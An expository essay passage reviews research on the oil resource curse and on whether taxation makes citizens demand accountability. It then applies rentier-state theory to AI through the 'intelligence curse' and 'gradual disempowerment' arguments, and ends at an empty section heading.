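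In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner (2021) criticize researchers for often confusing the survival of dictatorships with the level of democracy. A dictator who bans the last opposition newspaper lowers his country's democracy score without changing who rules. They describe a 2007 study in which Jay Ulfelder tested survival directly. Ulfelder looked only at autocracies and recorded the year, if any, in which an elected leader with real power took over. The chance of this was very small in a typical year, and dependence on resources made it smaller.

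In a 2010 study, Silje Aslaksen compared each country with itself over time and still found that countries became less democratic as oil grew in importance. An increase in oil extraction equal to 10 per cent of GDP eventually lowered a country's political rights by about half a point on a seven-point scale.

### What happens when oil production falls

If oil keeps dictators in power, they should become weaker as the oil runs out. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, studied 36 countries whose oil production per head had peaked and then declined for at least ten years. The timing of the peak depends on geology, prices and regulation, so rulers find it hard to predict. Studying these declines is therefore a better test than simply comparing countries with more and less oil.

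Ten years after the peak, 33 of the 36 countries had become more democratic. Many countries without falling oil production were also democratising in the same period, so Andersen and colleagues measured each country against the average trend among the oil producers in their study. After 15 years, democracy had risen by about 9 percentage points more than this trend.

Countries that peaked after 1980 gained about 13 points. Those that peaked earlier gained about 8 points, which was not statistically significant. The largest producers in the later group gained about 20 points, but there were only six of them.

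The order of events also fits the theory. In the 27 countries with data, government revenue began to fall a year after the peak and was lower by about 10 per cent of GDP after ten years. Protests for democracy became more common and elections more competitive, while the government's use of violence stayed about the same at first. Democracy followed the average trend in the ten years before the peak, which makes it less likely that a war or revolution both cut oil production and changed the government.

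The gains look less impressive next to countries without oil. The oil countries that peaked after 1980 had been falling behind non-oil countries in democracy for years. After the peak they stopped falling further behind, but they remained much less democratic.

### Arabia and Latin America

Smith and Waldner argue that the oil curse, if it exists, is largely confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Ross's earlier results partly support this. When he controlled for the peninsula's other distinctive features, the estimated effect of oil fell by about 60 per cent.

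Smith and Waldner think even the Arabian evidence is misleading, because of survivorship bias. In a hypothetical case, ten small sheikhdoms lie on the Gulf coast, each ruled by one family. Foreign powers protect the five with oil, which become independent states, and a larger neighbour absorbs the other five. A researcher who later compares independent countries will find five small autocracies with oil and none without it, and may conclude that oil made them autocratic. But all ten were autocracies from the start, and oil only affected which of them survived as countries. When Smith and Waldner corrected for this bias, they no longer found an oil curse.

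Their correction weakens the claim that oil creates autocracy more than the claim that oil preserves it. Oil may have led to the independence of Kuwait and Qatar, and oil money may also have helped their ruling families stay in power since.

Long-lived dictatorships in oil-producing Mexico and Indonesia gave way to democracy at the end of the twentieth century. Smith and Waldner find that oil producers became democratic in Latin America and stayed autocratic in the Middle East, with some of each in Africa and Southeast Asia. Ahmadov combined the results of 29 earlier studies in 2014 and found that oil had a small negative effect on democracy overall but a positive one in Latin America.

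The political scientist Thad Dunning offered an explanation in *Crude Democracy* (2008). As Blanco and colleagues summarise it, oil income makes wealthy elites less afraid that a democratic government will tax or confiscate their property. Suppose the poor majority will vote for 200 in public spending. Without oil, the rich must pay all of it, and they may prefer to support a coup. If oil provides 150, they pay only 50. Oil income reassures them more in a very unequal country, where voters would otherwise take more from them.

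The argument applies better to Latin America, where the rich owned land and businesses, than to the Gulf, where many of the richest people lived on oil income and would have more to lose if voters controlled it.

The evidence that oil helps dictators survive is stronger than the evidence for a general effect on democracy. In *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, Schmoll and Swenson write that scholars still disagree about whether a curse exists, but that there is substantial evidence that large oil wealth stabilises authoritarian rule. The transition rates after 1980, Ulfelder's study and the changes after peak production also support this. The effect seems to depend on the period and the region, and in Mexico and Indonesia oil did not keep the rulers in power.

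### Oil in existing democracies

Researchers agree much less about whether oil endangers democracies. In 2009 Kevin Morrison concluded that oil made both dictatorships and democracies more stable, because a government with oil money can satisfy people who might otherwise overthrow it. When Lall filled in the missing figures and reran Morrison's calculations, oil still prolonged dictatorships but destabilised democracies, and only after 1980. Other studies found no effect on democracies. Because the disagreement depends on how researchers fill gaps in the data, these studies are a weak basis for predicting what would happen in any particular democracy.

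The effect of oil may depend on how old and strong a country's democracy is. Kevin Tsui studied several decades of data on countries that made major oil discoveries. Those that were undemocratic at the start ended up about 10 percentage points below the general trend towards democracy, while those that were at least partly democratic did no worse than other countries. In Africa, where many democracies were new and fragile in the 1990s, Jensen and Wantchekon found that countries dependent on resources were more likely to slide back towards autocracy between 1994 and 1998.

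Oil can also weaken competition without ending democracy. Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026), in *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse*, used a 1997 Brazilian law that divides offshore oil royalties among municipalities by a fixed formula. A town's share depends on its population, the oil price and the position of its coastline, none of which its mayor can change. Over the next decade, Brazil found large new offshore fields, and some towns received far more money than similar towns nearby.

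Bhavnani and colleagues report that the extra money helped incumbents win re-election chiefly in towns where courts, councils and auditors were too weak to check them. Incumbents in those towns hired more public employees and spent more on their campaigns. The researchers expected the money to make no difference to re-election where institutions were strong. All the towns were subject to Brazil's democratic national government, so the study cannot show what would happen if the national government, with no higher authority over it, received the windfall.

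Guyana, which only recently began producing oil, may eventually provide such a test. Swenson and Schmoll find that oil has so far not transformed its politics in the way the resource curse would suggest.

### Whether state control of the rents is the cause

The argument that dictators benefit because the state collects the rents is plausible but hard to test. *Oil “Rents” and Political Development* objects that most studies have not measured the rents. Two countries might each produce 100 barrels per head and sell them at 80 dollars, giving each an oil income of 8,000 dollars per head. If a barrel costs 10 dollars to produce in the first country and the government takes 90 per cent of the rent, that government receives 6,300 dollars per head. If a barrel costs 50 dollars to produce in the second and the government takes half the rent, it receives 1,500. A researcher who measures the value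 of oil production will treat the two countries as equal.

Haber and Menaldo collected figures on the share of government revenue that came from resources, but only for 18 countries. Andersen and Ross used these figures to look for a change after 1980 and found one. Before 1980, a government that relied more on resources tended to be slightly more democratic. Afterwards this tendency disappeared, but the figures do not show a clear negative effect. Andersen and Ross argue that the share of revenue does not measure how much money a ruler has to spend, which is part of how oil keeps him in power.

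The decline in revenue after peak production is better evidence, because it came before most of the rise in democracy. But falling production could also weaken a ruler in ways other than lost revenue, such as by putting oil workers and contractors out of work.

Evidence from the United States suggests that oil can help incumbents even when the state doesn't own it. Ellis Goldberg, Erik Wibbels and Eric Mvukiyehe compared American states as far back as the late 1920s. States with more oil and coal had lower taxes and less competitive elections for governor, although private companies owned these resources. Incumbents there also won more votes and larger majorities. State governments could still tax the producers, as Texas did, and may have collected enough of the rent to keep other taxes low. Officials might therefore gain some protection from voters by taxing an industry they don't own or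 run.

A more decisive test would date each country's takeover of its oil and compare countries in the same years, when they faced the same oil price. If state control of the rents is the cause, dictatorships that took over their oil early should have become harder to remove sooner than those that took over late. Andersen and Ross did not attempt this because they could not date each government's takeover to a single year.

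## Does paying tax make citizens demand more? Experiments and local windfalls

Rentier state theory depends on the claim that people who pay tax watch their government more closely than people whose government is funded in other ways. Comparing countries is a poor test of this claim, because low-tax countries differ from others in many other ways. Experimenters can avoid this problem by randomly choosing who pays a tax, or who hears about one, and then recording what people do.

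Most of these experiments took place in poor countries where few people pay income tax. Their results help predict how citizens might behave if they received regular payments from the state and owed no tax.

### A game about tax and punishment

In 2014 the political scientist Lucy Martin proposed that taxpayers are harder to please because of loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. She tested this with a game in which citizens could pay to punish a leader who kept too much public money. Martin and others ran the game again in Kampala, Uganda, in 2017 (de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues, *Owning It*, 2020).

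In one experiment, 415 people played citizens. Half of them received 10 units, worth 100 Ugandan shillings each, and paid 5 in tax. The researchers doubled the tax and gave the 10 units to a leader, who divided them between himself and the citizen. The other citizens received 5 units and paid nothing, and their leaders received 10 units, which the researchers called oil, foreign aid or a grant. Each citizen named the smallest transfer she would accept. If the leader passed on less, she paid 1 unit to make him lose 4. She met a different leader in every round, so punishing one could not increase what she received later.

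If the leader passes on 3 units, both kinds of citizen end up with 8. But the taxpayer began with 10 and has lost 2, while the other citizen began with 5 and has gained 3. If people feel a loss twice as strongly as a gain, the taxpayer feels 4 units worse off and the other citizen feels 3 units better off.

The taxpayers demanded 0.42 units more than the others. Average demands ranged from 4.3 to 5.4 units, depending on the version of the game, so paying tax raised them by a little under a tenth. In a similar game in Ghana in 2016, taxpayers also demanded more. Punishing the leader was cheap and safe in both countries, but opposing a real government is often harder and riskier.

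Some economists have proposed that oil states pay their oil income to citizens and tax part of it back, to make governments more accountable. *Public Resources and Accountability* (Alvarado, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) reports that in an online experiment by Ingrid Hoem Sjursen, a tax made people more willing to punish a leader only if they had earned the money and already had it in their possession. Taxing an unearned payment might therefore do little to make citizens more willing to punish their leaders.

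### Tax and information in Indonesia

Laura Paler tested this question in a poor district of Indonesia, in a field experiment published in 2013. She simulated a tax for some participants and presented the district's money to others as a windfall. She also varied how much participants learned about the budget.

As Alvarado and colleagues summarise her results, the tax made people more willing to monitor the budget. It increased willingness to punish officials only among people who had received little information. People who knew more about the budget were equally intolerant of misuse whether or not they had paid. The tax did not increase political participation or make people feel they had more power over the government.

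FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in a register of replications, lists one attempt to recalculate Paler's results from her own data and code. The attempt reproduced seven of her eight claims, although the register labels it a failure. It checked only her calculations, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment in Indonesia.

If Paler is right, people who owe no tax could be as demanding as taxpayers once they know how officials spend public money. But taxpayers in her experiment were more eager to seek that information. People who pay no tax may depend more on journalists, auditors and opposition parties to look for it.

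### Hearing about taxes in Ghana and Uganda

Telling people that public money comes from taxes seems to have less effect than making them pay. *On Revenues and Accountability* (de la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues, 2018) describes surveys of 3,653 Ghanaians and 3,186 Ugandans. Interviewers told each person that the government would receive a large sum over the next few years, at least 2.1 billion cedis in Ghana or 5 trillion shillings in Uganda. They told some people that the money would come from oil, others from taxes, and others from foreign aid.

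The interviewers then asked everyone to sign a petition for an independent agency to track the money. About 53 per cent of the Ghanaians and 51 per cent of the Ugandans signed in their own names. They could also give part of their payment for the interview to a group that monitors the government, and 48 per cent of the Ghanaians and 58 per cent of the Ugandans did. People who had heard about taxes were no more likely to sign or donate than those who had heard about oil or aid. The result was the same among those who could remember the source of the money later in the interview.

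About 500 current and former members of parliament took part in a shorter version. They did not think they had more influence over tax money, or that it would do the public more good. *Foreign Aid, Oil Revenues, and Political Accountability*, which covers six experiments in the same two countries, likewise found no difference between oil and aid.

These findings are evidence against the idea that oil money makes people indifferent to corruption. They are weaker evidence about the effects of paying tax, because the interviewers changed only what people heard, not the taxes they paid.

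Many of those taxes are also easy to overlook. A shopper who pays value added tax sees a higher price and may not think of herself as a taxpayer. The abstract of the published version, *Oil and aid revenue produce equal demands for accountability as taxes*, gives this as one possible reason for the result. The other is that Ghanaians and Ugandans may feel that all public money belongs to them.

In *Do Indirect Taxes Bite?*, de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues (2020) argue that indirect taxes now make up most tax revenue worldwide, and that hidden taxes such as value added tax may provoke much weaker demands than taxes people pay directly. If so, a person who lives on public payments and pays tax only on purchases may demand no more of government than someone who pays no tax at all.

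### The first property tax in Kananga

The most realistic experiment took place in Kananga, a city of about a million people in the Democratic Republic of Congo. When the country divided its provinces in 2015, the provincial government in Kananga lost a diamond-rich territory and, according to the finance minister, 40 per cent of its revenue. The governor turned to a property tax that the government had never seriously tried to collect from ordinary households.

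Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* studies the 2016 campaign, in which the government randomly chose which neighbourhoods its tax collectors would visit. The collectors went door to door, wrote a taxpayer number on each house and asked for the tax. Most owners owed about 2 dollars a year, roughly a day's income for a typical household. In the other neighbourhoods, owners were still supposed to pay at the tax ministry, but almost nobody did. Fighting later prevented interviews in one part of the city, so the study covers 356 neighbourhoods.

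The share of owners who paid rose from 0.1 per cent to 11.6 per cent. Weigel then measured whether residents made demands on the government, either by attending a public meeting with officials about taxes and spending or by submitting an anonymous evaluation of the government at a drop box in the city centre. In the neighbourhoods without collectors, 16 per cent of the people interviewed did at least one of these things. The campaign raised participation by 5 percentage points, even though taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income in transport and lost time.

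If paying the tax had caused the whole increase, participation among payers would have had to rise by about 43 percentage points, since they were only 11.6 per cent of owners. But Weigel found that payers took part no more than registered owners who had not paid. Registered households were about 4 points more likely to take part than households that the collectors had missed. This comparison is less reliable than the main result because the government did not choose at random whom to register within a neighbourhood, although Weigel thinks most of the omissions were mistakes.

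He thinks bargaining is the best explanation. Most comments at the meetings were demands for better services or more say in government in return for paying tax in future. "Erosion threatens our neighborhoods, and the government does nothing," one resident complained, and asked why people should pay. The historical accounts on which rentier state theory relies describe similar demands on early modern European rulers.

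But some people who had already paid also took part, although they could no longer threaten to withhold that year's tax. The campaign may also have changed people's view of the government. Residents of taxed neighbourhoods thought that the government raised more money, wasted less of it and had a greater duty to provide services. People who believe that a government has money to spend have more reason to ask for some. This is probably not the main explanation, because residents of untaxed neighbourhoods next to taxed ones could also see the collectors at work but did not become more active.

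The two explanations lead to different predictions about people who receive public payments. If people make demands because they learn that the state has money, a monthly payment could prompt demands too. If demands arise from bargaining, recipients are in a weak position because they have no tax to withhold. A government that registers people to pay them also learns where they live and can threaten to stop the payments.

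The increase in participation showed no sign of fading during Weigel's study, which measured it an average of eight months after the collectors' visits. But ICTD, a research centre on taxation and development, points out that most residents had never been asked for this tax before. The effect might shrink as they got used to it. Residents also didn't gain the power to remove anyone in government. The government was autocratic in practice and had cancelled the elections due in 2016 and 2017.

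### A sense of ownership without paying

People might defend public money that didn't come from their taxes if they thought of it as theirs. In the Kampala game, an untaxed citizen who receives 3 units has gained 3. But if she believes half of the leader's 10 units belongs to her, she has received 2 less than she thinks she is owed, and may be as angry as a taxpayer who has lost 2. De la Cuesta and colleagues therefore argue that what matters is "psychological ownership", a person's feeling that something is hers, whether or not she legally owns it.

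They tested this with 412 more citizens, none of whom paid tax. All were told that the leader's money came from oil. Telling some of them that oil money was meant to belong to all Ugandans made no difference to their demands. Others, told that 5 of the 10 units represented "the share of the oil money that belongs to you", demanded 0.44 units more than the rest, about the same increase as taxation had produced. In a version about foreign aid, with 205 citizens, the increase was 0.40 units.

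The researchers asked citizens afterwards how much they felt the money had belonged to them. In the aid version this feeling had grown, and it accounted for about half of the increase in demands. In the oil version the growth was too small to distinguish from chance, possibly because the question offered only four answers. Citizens may also have demanded more simply because the researchers, by naming 5 units, had told them what a fair transfer was. The general statement about all Ugandans named no figure, so it cannot rule this out.

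Outside the laboratory, the effect of ownership was weaker. The same team surveyed 2,514 Ugandans and told some of them how much oil or aid money Uganda had received and how it could have helped them. In their abstract, the researchers present the results as support for their theory. But according to Alvarado and colleagues, people in the full sample felt more ownership without becoming clearly more likely to act. Only those who had felt powerless in politics took more action.

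Alvarado and colleagues ran their own experiment in Peru in February 2024. Half of the income tax that mining companies pay there goes to regional and local governments. The researchers chose four districts that received similar sums from mining and from local taxes, and interviewed 1,950 people. Interviewers told some people about the mining money and others about the taxes, always giving the size of the budget. To strengthen the sense of ownership, they told some of the first group that the mining money compensated local people for the extraction of their community's resources, and some of the second group that the tax money came from "villagers like you".

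The message about taxes made people feel slightly more strongly that the money was theirs, but only among those who said they paid at least two kinds of tax. It also increased their stated interest in monitoring the local government, but did not make them more likely to sign a request for a public meeting or to give up a tenth of their interview fee to send the mayor a postcard. The message about mining did not make people feel that the money was theirs.

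Unexpectedly, people who had heard about taxes were more likely than those who had heard about mining to use their postcards to request something for their own family or community instead of the whole district. Few people sent a postcard, so the result needs to be replicated. But it shows that citizens who feel entitled to public money may want a larger share for themselves, and not necessarily an honest government.

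A payment such as Alaska's annual oil-fund dividend gives each resident a definite sum, as the successful message in Kampala did. The Kampala result suggests that people would resist a cut to such a payment. It does not show that they would object to the waste of money they were never going to receive, because citizens in the game judged only what the leader gave them.

Rulers can also discourage citizens from seeing public wealth as their own. Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, has called the country's oil reserves "my oil". Officials who paid citizens from public income might similarly describe the payments as gifts.

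### What Brazilian mayors did with money they had not taxed

Unlike the experiments, which measured what citizens wanted, studies of Brazilian towns examined what officials did. In a 2013 study, Francesco Caselli and Guy Michaels compared municipalities that produced different amounts of oil. Those with more oil received more royalty revenue and reported spending much of it on housing, education, health and other services. But household surveys and official records showed that public services, social payments and household incomes had improved much less than the reported spending implied, if at all.

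Some of the missing money may have gone into corruption and patronage. But even an honest mayor might get poor results from royalties. If she hires twenty teachers when the oil price is high, she may have to dismiss them when it falls, so she has a reason to choose temporary projects.

In 2013, Fernanda Brollo, Tommaso Nannicini, Roberto Perotti and Guido Tabellini studied another kind of untaxed money, federal grants to Brazilian municipalities. These grants jump when a town's population passes certain thresholds, so a town just above a threshold receives noticeably more than an otherwise similar town just below it. Federal auditors found more corruption in the towns with larger grants. The mayor's challengers there were also less educated, which the researchers took as a sign of lower quality.

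A larger budget could lead to more theft even if voters' standards stayed the same. Suppose voters re-elect any mayor who provides services worth 80. With a budget of 100, he can steal 20 and keep his job. If a grant raises the budget to 150 and voters don't hear of it, he can steal 70. Politics then becomes more attractive to people who want to steal. Voters who knew about the grant could demand services worth 130, which would leave him with 20 again.

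Neither study compares a town living on taxes with one living on grants of the same size. The towns with more oil or larger grants had bigger budgets, and a mayor might steal more from a bigger budget whatever its source. Lucie Gadenne, in Brazil, and Luis Martínez, in Colombia, came closer by comparing extra tax revenue with extra money from elsewhere. According to Alvarado and colleagues' summary of this research, taxes led to more public services, while windfalls increased corruption and patronage and had no effect on services. That supports the theory but does not show that angry taxpayers were the reason. The reason could instead be that taxes are steadier than royalties, or that voters find it easier to estimate how much tax a government collects.

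People who receive a public payment would at least know how much they got. Suppose a government receives 150 per citizen from an asset it owns, pays out 100 and keeps 50 for its own spending. If it cuts the payment to 60, everyone will notice. If its income rises to 250 and it still pays 100, nobody loses money they were already getting, and officials have 150 per citizen to spend instead of 50.

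## The intelligence curse: the theory applied to AI in 2025

An oil state can do without its citizens' taxes, but it still needs guards, civil servants and port workers, who can strike, desert or refuse orders. Two works from early 2025 argued that AI could end this dependence too, leaving governments with even less reason to serve the public than oil states have.

### Taxes, labour and soldiers

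Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence over society even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. In their account, governments and markets serve people both because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because they cannot function without people. The second reason may matter more, but it is easy to miss because nobody has seen a society where it didn't apply.

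A state needs its citizens' taxes, labour and military service. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on Tilly and Levi, think rulers made concessions to get these things. They cite rentier states as an example of what happens when a state needs its citizens less.

If AI systems produced most of a country's output, most of its tax revenue would come from the profits they generated. A finance minister might then raise more revenue by helping a data centre get electricity than by helping a university train engineers.

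Soldiers and police limit a government in two ways. It cannot badly mistreat the groups it recruits from, because its soldiers and police may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. Venezuela's army split over Hugo Chávez in 2002, but an army of autonomous drones would have obeyed whoever could give it orders. AI surveillance might also let a government stop protests before they begin.

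Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to the legal system. People now write, interpret and enforce the law, and use their own judgment when they apply it. If AI systems took over much of this work, the law could become so complex that citizens would need AI to understand their rights.

Governments would also have reasons to automate. A state that kept human officials and soldiers might fall behind its rivals, and software could cost less than a bureaucracy. Unlike the managers of some national oil companies, AI officials would not take bribes or build up power of their own if the government could control them. Venezuela's oil managers went on strike. AI systems in their jobs would not have done so, although the company that supplied them might have switched them off.

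The historical part of the argument has some support. *Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026) reviewed research on why ruling elites agreed to share power and found three main reasons. Economic growth often narrowed the gap between rich and poor, so elites had less to lose from voters who wanted redistribution. Governments needed large armies and the money to pay for them, and European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around the time of major wars. Industry needed educated workers. The review concentrated on reforms that rulers led or assisted and set revolutions aside, so it is a poor guide to how much rulers conceded out of fear.

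These are reasons for introducing democracy, and a country might keep it after they no longer apply. Von Knebel treats its survival as a separate question. He suggests that democracies have lasted because they grew faster, won more of their wars and made better decisions in a crisis. He expects AI to reduce these advantages too. This forecast is hard to judge from the evidence on oil, because researchers disagree about whether oil endangers established democracies.

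### When the state pays everyone

The state could respond by taxing AI profits and sharing out the money, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would make people more dependent on the state just as it came to need them less.

A worker who earns 1,000 dollars a month and pays 300 in tax has 700 to spend. If she emigrates, the government loses 300 dollars a month. If AI takes her job and the government pays her 700 instead, she can buy as much as before, but the government would now save 700 dollars a month if she left. She can no longer strike, and an official who wants to punish her can stop the payment. Kulveit and colleagues write that the state would have "gained economic leverage over humans".

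How much leverage a government gained by paying its citizens would depend on the rules. If the law guaranteed every citizen the same payment and independent courts enforced it, no official could easily single out one person. A government that cut everyone's payment would anger millions of voters. But both protections rely on courts and elections, which Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken.

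### From job losses to the intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) concentrates on money. It argues that companies first stop hiring junior staff. In its example, an AI system does a junior employee's work for 10,000 dollars a year, at least 80 per cent less than the employee costs. As the systems improve, companies dismiss experienced staff too, and eventually managers. Income moves from workers to the owners of AI, land, energy and other capital, and talented people who own none of these lose their chance to advance.

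Drago and Laine give two reasons why states and companies look after ordinary people. People bring in money as taxpayers and workers, and they can threaten a government's hold on power by voting or rebelling. AI that replaces workers removes the first reason, so states cut spending on schools and welfare, and companies stop paying salaries. This also weakens the second reason, because people without money find it harder to make demands. Drago and Laine call the resulting loss of incentive to invest in people the intelligence curse.

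### What AI does to the return on schooling

Oil income alone does not make schooling a bad investment for the state. In the earlier example, schooling that cost the state 10 raised a child's later output by 40, and a 30 per cent tax on that increase returned 12 whether or not the government had oil.

AI could reduce the 40 that schooling adds to the child's taxable output. If AI can do most of what she learned to do, her schooling might add only 10. The state would then collect 3 in tax on schooling that cost it 10, and even a tax of 100 per cent would only recover the cost. Her parents would have no financial reason to pay the 10 themselves, because she would keep only 7 after tax.

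A government's incentive to invest in people can weaken years before AI replaces anyone. A child who starts school today will not pay much tax for 15 or 20 years. If a government thinks her schooling is equally likely to add 40 or 10 to her output, it expects an average of 25. It would collect 7.5 of that in tax, which is 2.5 less than the schooling costs. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment", and they expect firms and individuals to respond in the same way.

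AI could also make schooling more valuable. At a tax rate of 30 per cent, the state breaks even when schooling adds about 33 to output. If AI tools made educated workers so productive that schooling added 80, the state would collect 24 in tax, a net gain of 14. Nobody knows which effect will be larger in which jobs. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), a political science preprint, reports that current models differ widely on which occupations are vulnerable.

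A government may also build schools that lose money. With 1,000 coming in from AI, it could easily cover a loss of 7, and voters may want schools for reasons unrelated to output. Drago and Laine accept that most parents would still prefer a human teacher, but argue that parents without an income could not pay one and that the state would gain nothing by doing so. In a democracy, however, a popular school can help ministers win the next election even if it never earns back its cost.

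### Why the effect might be stronger than oil's

*The Intelligence Curse* gives reasons to expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil has. An oil state still needs people to run its economy, army and bureaucracy, while AI and robots could eventually replace them in all three. Oil also runs out or loses its market. Saudi Arabia is trying to develop other industries for this reason, and Drago and Laine connect that effort with its reforms to the treatment of women. AI will not run out and will keep improving, so they expect governments to have much less reason to diversify.

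However, the rent from AI may not last as long as the technology itself. Drago and Laine note that the price of using AI models is falling exceptionally quickly, and competition between developers could remove most of their profit and pass much of the benefit to customers as lower prices. The remaining rent might go to the owners of scarce resources such as chips, land and electricity. A government that depended on taxing AI developers would then have to find other revenue, much as an oil state does when oil prices fall.

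The point about soldiers is harder to answer. Eibl and Hertog found that oil-rich rulers provided more schooling when an organised movement threatened to overthrow them. Drago and Laine do not expect this to protect people from an autocracy with advanced AI. A ruler who gives way under threat can return to repression later, and with AI he could detect nearly every serious threat early. Cheap armed drones might also defeat an uprising. This argument does not depend on where the government gets its money, because even a government funded entirely by income tax would have less to fear from its citizens if machines did its policing.

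### Does tax on AI profits count as rentier income?

A state that taxed AI profits would meet only some of Beblawi's conditions for a rentier state. Like oil companies, AI developers employ few people relative to their income. But their rents do not yet dominate any large economy, much of the money comes from customers at home, and private owners receive most of it before the government does.

Only an American developer's income from foreign customers resembles classic rentier income. A German company that pays for an American model adds to American tax revenue, but its owners and staff have no vote in American elections. When the customers are American households, the government has a reason to care about their incomes, because the developer will sell less if they become poor.

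Drago and Laine anticipate this difficulty. They argue that in an economy without wages, companies would trade with one another, and states and wealthy owners would buy what they needed for projects such as controlling territory or colonising Mars. If most production served these buyers, officials could collect domestic taxes without worrying about household incomes. Domestic AI rents would then have much the same political effect as foreign oil rents. But this requires AI to replace nearly all workers, and until then AI developers will earn part of their income from people with jobs.

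AI income goes to private companies first, whereas Kuwait's oil money went directly to the state. A government that taxes AI developers is therefore closer to the position of the Arab governments that had to coax money out of citizens working abroad. It may not depend on ordinary taxpayers, but it may still have to keep a few large ones content.

A state funded by AI revenue could still count as a rentier state under the looser definition, which includes domestic rents. Corporate tax receipts would overstate its dependence on AI rents, however, because they include tax on normal profits and on companies outside AI, such as supermarkets and banks.

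### How far the United States is from the yardsticks

Drago and Laine nevertheless use corporate tax to judge how close a country is to the intelligence curse. They compare the share of government revenue that comes from corporate tax in the average OECD country with the share that comes from oil or mining in three resource-rich countries. They write that the curse "is taking hold" when other governments' revenue looks more like that of these three countries than like the OECD average. The table adds the US federal government in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025.

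| Government | Source of revenue | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| United States (federal), 2025 | Corporate income tax | Just under 9% |
| OECD average, 2022 | Corporate taxes | 11.5% |
| Norway | Oil | About 30% |
| Democratic Republic of Congo | Mining | About a third |
| Saudi Arabia | Oil | 75% |

The federal government collected about 5.2 trillion dollars that year. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied more than four fifths of it, and corporate tax supplied about 450 billion dollars. To reach Norway's 30 per cent of revenue while other revenue stayed the same, corporate tax would have to rise to about 2 trillion dollars. At the federal rate of 21 per cent, that increase would require roughly 7.6 trillion dollars of additional taxable profit, about a quarter of the American economy.

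The share could also rise because wages fell. If income and payroll taxes halved, corporate tax would need to reach only 1.1 trillion dollars to make up 30 per cent of revenue, but total revenue would drop to about 3.7 trillion dollars. The government would match Norway's percentage with far less money to spend, and would have little of the independence that Beblawi saw in the Gulf.

Corporate tax can also miss AI income. Shareholders who sell AI shares at a profit pay individual income tax on the gain, and AI engineers pay it on their salaries. The US government could therefore come to rely heavily on AI while its budget still appeared to be funded by ordinary taxpayers.

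Comparing Norway and Congo shows a further weakness. Both get a similar share of their revenue from resources, but Norway is one of the world's most stable democracies and Congo has suffered decades of war and authoritarian rule. A government's dependence on rents is a warning sign only when considered together with its institutions and how much money it receives per citizen.

*The Intelligence Curse* also uses Congo to show that resource wealth can leave people poor. The country has an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals, and in 2024 nearly three quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day. But untapped minerals bring in no revenue, so they cannot have freed the government from relying on taxes. The essay quotes a World Bank passage that attributes the poverty to conflict, political upheaval and instability.

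### Comfortable citizens without power

*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), a paper that proposes a tax on the use of AI models, goes further than Drago and Laine. It states that Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman earn most of their income from oil, yet most of their citizens "live in abject poverty". The claim about poverty is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Saudi Arabia is a high-income country whose government provides its citizens with free schools and health care. In Oman, child mortality had fallen far below the regional average by 2010, as Drago and Laine report. Venezuela does have mass poverty, but it became much worse after oil income collapsed.

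The mistake matters because it draws attention to poverty instead of a lack of political power. Citizens of the Gulf monarchies usually live well but cannot remove their rulers. A country living on AI rents might likewise give its citizens generous payments but no effective elections, and poverty statistics would not reveal the problem.

Rich democracies already support many people who do not work. The US government spent about 1.6 trillion dollars on Social Security in 2025, more than a fifth of its budget, and most recipients were retired. Pensioners bring in less revenue than they cost, but they vote in large numbers, and politicians rarely dare to cut their benefits. They are a counterexample to the idea that a state supports only people who earn it money.

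The comparison has limits. Pensioners paid taxes for decades and feel that they have earned their benefits. Younger workers support the system partly because they expect to retire one day. Pensioners also live in a state that still depends on other people's work. Nobody has seen how well elections would function in a country where almost no one worked and machines did most of the policing.

Drago and Laine put much of their hope in democracy. They cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries that were already fairly democratic avoided the damage. Norway is their main example. The United States and much of Europe also already have established elections, so by this evidence they should be safer than the rentier comparison suggests. However, Drago and Laine warn that freedom has been declining around the world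 for 19 years.

### Who would lose power

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response to Kulveit and colleagues, argues that humanity as a whole would keep its economic power. People would stop earning wages, but they would still own the capital, which AI systems could invest for them. If AI systems somehow earned their own money, governments could tax it at more than 50 per cent and give it to people. The critic also thinks that a gradual problem, unlike a sudden takeover, leaves time to respond as it appears.

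Kulveit and colleagues had already warned against relying on the state to repair the economy. *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* adds that although states can regulate economies and culture can influence states, all three are coming to rely less on people at the same time. Using one to fix another puts more strain on the system that must preserve people's power.

Defenders of the argument add that ownership is safe only while the state protects it. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on shares has nothing to fall back on if the government confiscates them.

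The critic accepts much of the political argument. Once citizens' work loses its value, states have less reason to put citizens' interests first, and power could concentrate among a fairly small number of capital owners, executives and officials. That is already the outcome rentier state theory warns about. It may make little difference to citizens outside this group whether its members later lose control to AI as well.

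Other critics object that economic incentives work slowly, and that an AI-enabled coup is a more urgent danger. Drago and Laine answer that coups become easier once people have lost their economic role. They also defend the long-run influence of incentives with an example from the ancient world. Bronze was scarce, so a small class of chariot warriors could dominate the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population, and power became less concentrated. The example supports their concern about automated armies better than their concern about revenue.

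Drago and Laine disagree with people who expect AI to make everyone so rich that the intelligence curse won't matter. They grant that wealth would lessen the harm, but they doubt "the long-run stability of any arrangement where you have no power". The Gulf monarchies have kept such an arrangement going for decades, largely with oil money. But their rulers have still needed human soldiers and officials, so their history doesn't show what would happen if a ruler could do without them.

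### Remedies that keep people earning

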